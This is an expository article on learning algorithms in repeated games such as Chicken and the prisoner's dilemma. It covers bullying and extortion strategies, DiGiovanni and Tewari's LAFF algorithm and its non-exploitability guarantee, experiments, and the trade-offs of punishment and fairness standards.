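A learner that always adapts to its opponent rewards an opponent that refuses to adapt. In Chicken, an opponent that always dares gets 1 per round, while such a learner gets 0.25. To prevent this, a learner must sometimes play something other than its best response, so that the opponent does not gain by bullying it.

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, named this kind of opponent Bully. Bully works out the other player's best reply to each of its own actions, then plays the action that gives it the best result given those replies, every round. Littman and Stone paired it with Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the value of each action from experience. In their version of Chicken, a player who dares gets 3.5 if the other player yields and 1 if both dare. Bully averaged 3.375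 over the last 5,000 of 30,000 rounds. The Q-learner's random exploration made it dare in 5% of rounds, which accounts for Bully's whole shortfall from 3.5, since 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375.

Littman and Stone conclude that Chicken gives players "an incentive to act stupid", because a player that seems unable to learn gets its way. If both players realize this, each puts off learning for as long as it can, and this standoff is itself a game of Chicken.

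They also tested a strategy called Godfather, which picks a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security values. Godfather plays its half of the pair, and if the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather holds the opponent to its security value in the next round. Against a Q-learner that could remember its own last action, Godfather averaged 2.95 in Chicken, where mutual yielding pays 3. Bully earned more, but the learner got a good reward only against Godfather.

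### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

Always defecting gains a bully little in the prisoner's dilemma, because the learner defects as well. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found subtler strategies that work. A player's surplus is its reward minus 0.2, the reward for mutual defection. An extortion strategy ensures that its user's average surplus is a fixed multiple of the opponent's. The version below uses a multiple of 3, with Press and Dyson's rewards divided by five to match the earlier table.

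| Last round | Extortioner's surplus | Opponent's surplus | Extortioner's probability of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.8 | −0.2 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To see why this works, count the extortioner's last move as 1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected. In every row, the probability in the last column minus that number equals

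5/26 × (extortioner's surplus − 3 × opponent's surplus).

Over a whole game, the expected values of these differences add up to the change in the extortioner's probability of cooperating between the first round and the round that would follow the last. That change lies between −1 and 1. The extortioner's expected total surplus is therefore within 5.2 points of three times the opponent's, however long the game lasts and whatever the opponent does.

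The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.38 a round and gives the extortioner 0.75. Mutual cooperation would give each 0.6. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that improved their score in small steps against an extortioner with a factor of 5. In every run, the opponent ended up cooperating fully, earning 0.32 a round while the extortioner earned 0.79.

Hedge would escape extortion but wouldn't profit from doing so. It treats the opponent's moves as fixed, so it learns to defect, and both players end up with 0.2. Only a learner that notices how its opponent reacts has a reason to give in. People can have that reason too. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports laboratory games in which extortionate computer players outperformed generous ones when the games were long and the human subjects knew they faced a computer. More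 than half of the extortioners averaged more than the reward for mutual cooperation. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (Dimou and McAvoy, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which a player can enforce a given relationship between the two players' rewards, including nonlinear ones.

A player that understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate, which hurts both sides. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal can work if the extortioner is watching and willing to lower its demand, but it is futile if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) examines "unbending" strategies, which hold out against extortion and can lead to fairness and cooperation.

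### A fair share that the learner can enforce

*Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* builds this kind of refusal into a learning algorithm. The algorithm needs a standard of fairness to decide what to refuse, and DiGiovanni and Tewari use the egalitarian bargaining solution. This solution chooses, from the pairs of average rewards the two players could achieve together, the pair that maximizes the smaller of their gains over their security values.

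In Chicken, each player's security value is 0.25. If the players flip a fair coin each round to decide who dares, each averages 0.625, which is 0.375 above their security value. No arrangement gives both players more. DiGiovanni and Tewari assume that both players know the two reward tables and see a shared random number each round, which serves as the coin.

The learner must also be able to enforce the arrangement by punishing departures from it. DiGiovanni and Tewari call an arrangement ε-enforceable if

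K × u₂ ≥ K × s₂ + r + ε.

Here u₂ is the opponent's average reward under the arrangement, s₂ is its security value, r is the most it can gain by departing from the arrangement for one round, and K is the longest punishment the learner can impose, in rounds. The left side is what the opponent earns by complying for K rounds. The right side is what it earns by departing once and then being held to its security value for K rounds, plus a safety margin ε.

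In the prisoner's dilemma, the egalitarian solution is mutual cooperation. An opponent gains 0.4 immediately by defecting. One round of punishment then reduces its payoff by 0.4, which only cancels the gain, so the learner has to punish for two rounds.

In Chicken, the coin-flip arrangement is self-enforcing because an opponent loses by departing from it. If the opponent dares when it is the learner's turn to dare, it gets 0 instead of 0.25, and if it yields when it is its own turn to dare, it gets 0.5 instead of 1. A bully that dares in every round against a learner following the coin averages 0.5, less than the 0.625 it would average by following the coin too.

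### The definition of non-exploitability

DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition applies to opponents with bounded memory, which follow a fixed rule based on the last K rounds. It has two parameters, a fairness threshold V and a margin η. An opponent's rule is exploitative if both of these conditions hold:

- Even the best reply to the rule earns the learner less than V − η a round.
- The rule would earn the opponent more than its fair share if the learner played its maximin strategy.

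A learner is non-exploitable if no exploitative rule can keep the opponent's average payoff above its fair share by a fixed amount. Formally, for every c > 0, the opponent's regret relative to its fair share plus c must grow in proportion to T.

In Chicken, always daring meets both conditions with V = 0.625 and a small η. The best reply to a bully who always dares earns only 0.25, and the bully earns 1 against a learner that plays safe by yielding. A non-exploitable learner must therefore hold the bully to about 0.625 or less in the long run. This is much stricter than non-manipulability, which lets the bully earn its Stackelberg value of 1.

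An opponent that copies the learner's last move isn't exploitative, because the learner can alternate between daring and yielding and average 0.625 against it.

### Three classes of opponent

A learner that played the egalitarian arrangement against everyone would be non-exploitable, but it would miss chances to do better against some opponents. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore also require low regret against three classes of opponent. Each class has its own benchmark, except that followers have two, depending on how little they will accept.

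| Opponent | What it does | Benchmark for the learner | Benchmark in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds | Best average reward against that rule | 0.625 if it copies the learner's last move |
| Follower that accepts any deal | Learns a best response once the learner settles on a policy | The most the learner can get from an enforceable arrangement | 1 |
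| Follower that insists on fairness | The same, but only if the best response pays it a fair share | The learner's fair share | 0.625 |
| Adversarial | Anything | Security value | 0.25 |

The second row means that the algorithm should itself bully an opponent that can be bullied. In Chicken, for example, it should always dare against fictitious play.

### How LAFF chooses what to do

The algorithm is called Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF). Like Manipulator and S++, it switches between simpler strategies, or experts. It has four:

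- *Conditional Follower* learns a best response with a version of Q-learning that has a proven regret bound.
- *Bully Leader* plays its half of the enforceable arrangement that is best for the learner, and punishes departures.
- *Egalitarian Leader* does the same for the fair arrangement. It uses the shortest punishment that works, and never punishes the opponent for anything it did before the fair proposal began.
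- *Conditional Maximin* plays the maximin strategy.

LAFF tries them in a fixed order, starting with the highest reward it could hope for.

| Stage | Expert | Target | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | Best enforceable reward | 1 |
| 2 | Bully Leader | Best enforceable reward | 1 |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | Fair share | 0.625 |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | Fair share | 0.625 |
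| 5 | Conditional Follower | Security value | 0.25 |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None | None |

LAFF divides the game into epochs of H rounds. After each epoch, it compares the expert's average reward with the target for the current stage. If the average falls short by more than an allowance for learning time and bad luck, LAFF moves to the next stage. The allowance shrinks as the expert is used for longer.

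The test for exploitation runs more often, every √H rounds, and only during the two experts that an opponent could exploit. If the learner's average reward is below V by more than slow learning could explain, Conditional Follower behaves like Egalitarian Leader from then on, including when LAFF returns to it at a later stage. Conditional Maximin switches to Egalitarian Leader for the rest of the game if the opponent's average reward is more than roughly its fair share.

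Suppose LAFF meets an opponent that always dares. In stage 1 it learns to yield, detects that it is getting only 0.25, and starts following the coin. It now averages 0.125, far below its target. In stage 2 it always dares, and both players get 0. In stages 3, 4 and 5 it follows the coin and misses each stage's target. In stage 6 it yields until it detects that the opponent is averaging 1, then follows the coin until the end. The opponent ends the game averaging 0.5 a round.

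### The theorem and its proof

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, LAFF's regret over T rounds against each class of opponent is at most of the order of

(SA log(T/δ))^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where S is the number of possible recent histories, including the coin flips, and A is the number of the learner's actions. Regret per round shrinks as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, LAFF is also non-exploitable in any game with an enforceable egalitarian solution.

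The regret bound applies to bounded-memory opponents only if they play every action with positive probability and give the learner a chance to earn at least V. It applies to adversarial opponents only if they earn clearly less than their fair share against the maximin strategy over every stretch of at least T^(1/4) rounds.

The proof of the regret bound must show that LAFF doesn't get stuck with the wrong expert. If LAFF stays with an expert whose target is above the benchmark for this opponent, it must be earning close to that target, so its regret is low. If it reaches the expert designed for this opponent, that expert earns close to the benchmark and the target is no higher than the benchmark, so LAFF very probably never fails the test that would make it move on. The exploitation tests also rarely raise false alarms, so LAFF rarely punishes an opponent that isn't exploiting it.

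For non-exploitability, the main step is a limit on what any opponent can earn against Egalitarian Leader. Over τ rounds, and after a short initial period, its total reward is very probably at most

τ × (fair share) + 3√(½ τ log(T/δ)) + K′ + 1,

where K′ is the length of the punishment. In a 200,000-round game of Chicken with δ = 0.05, this is an average of about 0.644. The exploitation tests very probably detect an exploitative opponent in the first half of an epoch, so most of the game remains for enforcing the fair arrangement. Bully Leader needs no such test. The egalitarian solution is Pareto-efficient, so an arrangement that is better for the learner cannot give the opponent more than its fair share.

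The theorem gives little protection in games of ordinary length. The margin η has to cover the errors Conditional Follower makes while learning, and in Chicken, η must be below 0.375 for constant daring to count as exploitative. Even with a memory of one round, there are 64 possible histories, and ignoring constants, η falls below 0.375 only when a single epoch lasts well over 100,000 rounds.

### Experiments

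DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 two-player games, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds each. They set V to the learner's fair share. In most games, LAFF's total regret stopped growing after a while, and Bully's regret against LAFF kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. (The Bully test left out four games in which the bully's preferred arrangement is also the fair one.)

In three games, LAFF's own regret kept growing linearly against Q-learning and against a forgiving version of tit-for-tat. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that the cause is the allowance in the test that decides when LAFF moves on. The allowance depends on unknown quantities, so they tuned it on four other games. They think longer games may also be necessary.

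They then ran a round robin among eight algorithms. The table shows what each algorithm earned against whichever of the eight earned the most against it. This directly measures how an algorithm fares when opponents choose theirs in response to it. Some of the games are asymmetric, so the two seats differ.

| Algorithm | Reward in the first seat | Reward in the second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.91 | 0.85 |
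| LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| S++ | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Q-learning | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious play | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| M-Qubed | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Manipulator | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Bully comes first because the best reply to it is to give in. LAFF comes second, and the best reply to it is another LAFF. Bully earned 0.91 and 0.85 in the two player positions against Q-learning but only 0.61 in either position against LAFF, so someone who expects to face LAFF has good reason not to use Bully.

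In a population simulation, algorithms became more common the better they scored against the current mix of opponents. Averaged over 1,000 runs, LAFF took over the whole population. An algorithm's score was the lower of its averages in the two seats, which favours algorithms that treat both seats alike. DiGiovanni and Tewari defend this choice by arguing that users don't know in advance which seat they will have.

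### The cost in safety

LAFF ends up earning 0.125 a round against a committed bully in Chicken, half its security value. It had a similar disadvantage against Bully in the round robin, where it earned 0.55 and 0.49, while Q-learning earned 0.68 and 0.63.

No design can avoid this loss entirely. If a learner yields in a fraction f of the rounds to a bully that always dares, the bully averages f and the learner averages 0.25f. Non-exploitability requires f to be at most 0.625 in the long run, so the learner gets at most 0.156. To be safe, the learner needs f to be close to 1. The two guarantees are therefore incompatible in Chicken, which is why the theorem excludes adversarial opponents that do too well against the maximin strategy. The same conflict arose in one of the experimental games, where Manipulator seems to have tried to exploit LAFF, and LAFF gave up its security value to punish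 it.

One reply is that a threat that works never has to be carried out. Punishment therefore lowers the learner's payoff only against opponents that bully it despite the threat, and the learner can expect fewer of them if its policy is publicly known.

The learner can also choose a punishment that sacrifices less of its own payoff. A learner in Chicken that yields in just under 62.5% of the rounds would still make bullying worse than cooperation for its opponent, and would earn 0.156 instead of LAFF's 0.125. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea in general. The punisher chooses the policy that earns it the most while keeping a best-responding opponent's payoff within a chosen limit.

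An online experiment tested punishment as a way to remove this incentive, using a game in which a person and a self-driving car meet at a one-lane bridge. The car that starts closer has the right of way, but a cautious self-driving car will back off if the person drives on without the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per crossing, minus a cent for every two seconds. After a participant bullied it this way, the experimental car drove slowly enough on the next crossing that the participant earned only about 2 cents. This was milder than the harshest possible punishment, which was to block the bridge indefinitely.

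About 15% of participants never bullied the car. Among the rest, most of the 31 who faced the punishing car stopped after a few rounds, while the 16 who faced a purely cautious car bullied it many more times. The punishing car also honked when a participant bullied it, so Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of the horn and the policy.

LAFF also punishes more often than it needs to. It reacts whenever its own reward as a follower is unfairly low, even if the opponent is doing badly too. DiGiovanni and Tewari think this may not need to change in practice, because an opponent has no incentive to insist on a policy that leaves both players worse off.

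The extortioner in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't count as exploitative under the definition, because it earns only 0.2 against the maximin strategy, which is to defect. LAFF resists it anyway. Conditional Follower would learn to cooperate for 0.38, but because this is well below the fair 0.6, it would start to enforce mutual cooperation. The extortioner never cooperates after both have defected, so the two soon get stuck on 0.2 each. The extortioner then earns far less than it would have by cooperating, but the learner also loses nearly half of what it would have earned by giving in.

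### Bullies outside the guarantee

The definition covers only opponents that follow a fixed rule with a short memory. DiGiovanni and Tewari chose this class because it is unclear how to find the best response to an algorithm that adapts to several kinds of opponent, and because bullying is the most common exploitative strategy in the literature. The limit on what an opponent can earn against Egalitarian Leader applies to all opponents, but one that changes its behaviour might avoid triggering the tests or exploit the order in which LAFF tries its experts.

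The experiments are somewhat reassuring because LAFF was its own best response in the pool, but none of the other seven algorithms was designed to exploit it. A stronger test would be to train an attacker against LAFF, as researchers did with KataGo.

LAFF's regret bound cannot extend to every adaptive opponent either. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that every learner fails with some adaptive partner, even when the only possible partners are ones that always forgive early mistakes.

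### Equilibrium between learning algorithms

Punishing a bully algorithm that never reacts can give the person who chose it a reason to choose another, even though the punishment looks pointless within a single game.

In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) require the learning algorithms themselves to be in equilibrium, so that no player gains by using a different one. Within polynomial time, the algorithms must reach a target reward and departing from them must become unprofitable. They prove that such an equilibrium exists in repeated games with perfect monitoring, where players can fully observe one another. The target can be either the reward of a Nash equilibrium or the highest total reward for all players. With imperfect monitoring, such an equilibrium does not always exist.

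DiGiovanni and Tewari prove less than this for LAFF, because non-exploitability rules out only one kind of profitable departure. In their round robin, two LAFFs were only narrowly in equilibrium, since switching to M-Qubed would have lowered the first player's payoff by 0.01 and the second player's by 0.02.

Bully paired with Q-learning was also an equilibrium, whichever user chose Bully. If both users choose Bully, each hoping the other will choose Q-learning, they get 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that LAFF is easier to agree on, because neither user has to accept the role of follower.

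### Punishing on statistical evidence

A shared coin lets the learner tell at once whether its opponent has broken their agreement. Without one, two players might agree on mixed strategies but see only each other's actions, so an opponent that dares 60% of the time instead of the agreed 50% can go undetected for quite a while.

*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) analyses punishment based on statistical evidence. Each player follows the agreed strategy and keeps testing whether the others' actions fit it. If a test rejects this, everyone switches permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The probability that the tests ever trigger punishment when all players have kept to the agreement must be at most γ, and the tests must detect any departure larger than ε within τ rounds on average. A smaller departure can gain at most ε.

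In this setting, each round's reward counts β times as much as the previous round's, so a patient player has β close to 1. If M is a player's highest possible reward, v its agreed reward and e its reward in the punishment equilibrium, then no player can gain more than ε + γ by departing from the agreement, provided that for every player

β^τ ≥ (M − (1 − γ)v)/(M − e).

Suppose M is 1, v is 0.6 and e is 0.2. If players detected every departure immediately and never made a mistake, β would need to be only 0.5 or higher. If γ is 0.05 and detection takes 100 rounds, β must be at least 0.994, so slow detection deters only very patient opponents.

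Capitaine and colleagues construct two tests. The first stays valid however often the players check it, so it limits the probability of a false punishment over an infinite game, but its guarantee covers only departures to another fixed mixture. The second divides the game into batches and tests each one separately. It deters departures of any kind, and, except after rare histories, no player gains much by departing at any point. However, its false alarms accumulate. If each batch had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the players would have a 63% chance of punishing each other by mistake within 100 batches.

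Like LAFF's tests, these tests have to distinguish bad behaviour from bad luck. But Capitaine and colleagues start from an agreement the players have already made, whereas LAFF has to choose what to enforce.

### When two learners disagree about fairness

The egalitarian solution is only one standard of fairness. In Chicken it coincides with the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, but in other games the two conflict.

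Suppose two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0. If both choose B, the first gets 0 and the second gets 0.2. Otherwise both get 0. Each player's security value is 0. In the Nash bargaining solution, both players choose A half the time and both choose B the other half, for average rewards of 0.5 and 0.1. In the egalitarian solution, both choose A a sixth of the time and both choose B the rest, so each player gets about 0.167.

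If the first player insists on its share under the Nash standard and the second on its share under the egalitarian one, no arrangement satisfies both. Each punishes the other as an exploiter, and both can end up with nothing. LAFF's theorem doesn't apply to this case, because it covers only followers that accept any deal or insist on the egalitarian share. DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with algorithms that have other reasonable standards.

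Designers could avoid the problem by agreeing on a standard before they deploy their algorithms. If they can't, a learner can lower its threshold V to accept a wider range of deals, including worse ones. With V = 0.4 in Chicken, an opponent can use the shared random number to dare in four rounds out of five. The learner's best reply then earns 0.4, while the opponent gets 0.85. LAFF doesn't treat this as exploitation because 0.4 meets the threshold.
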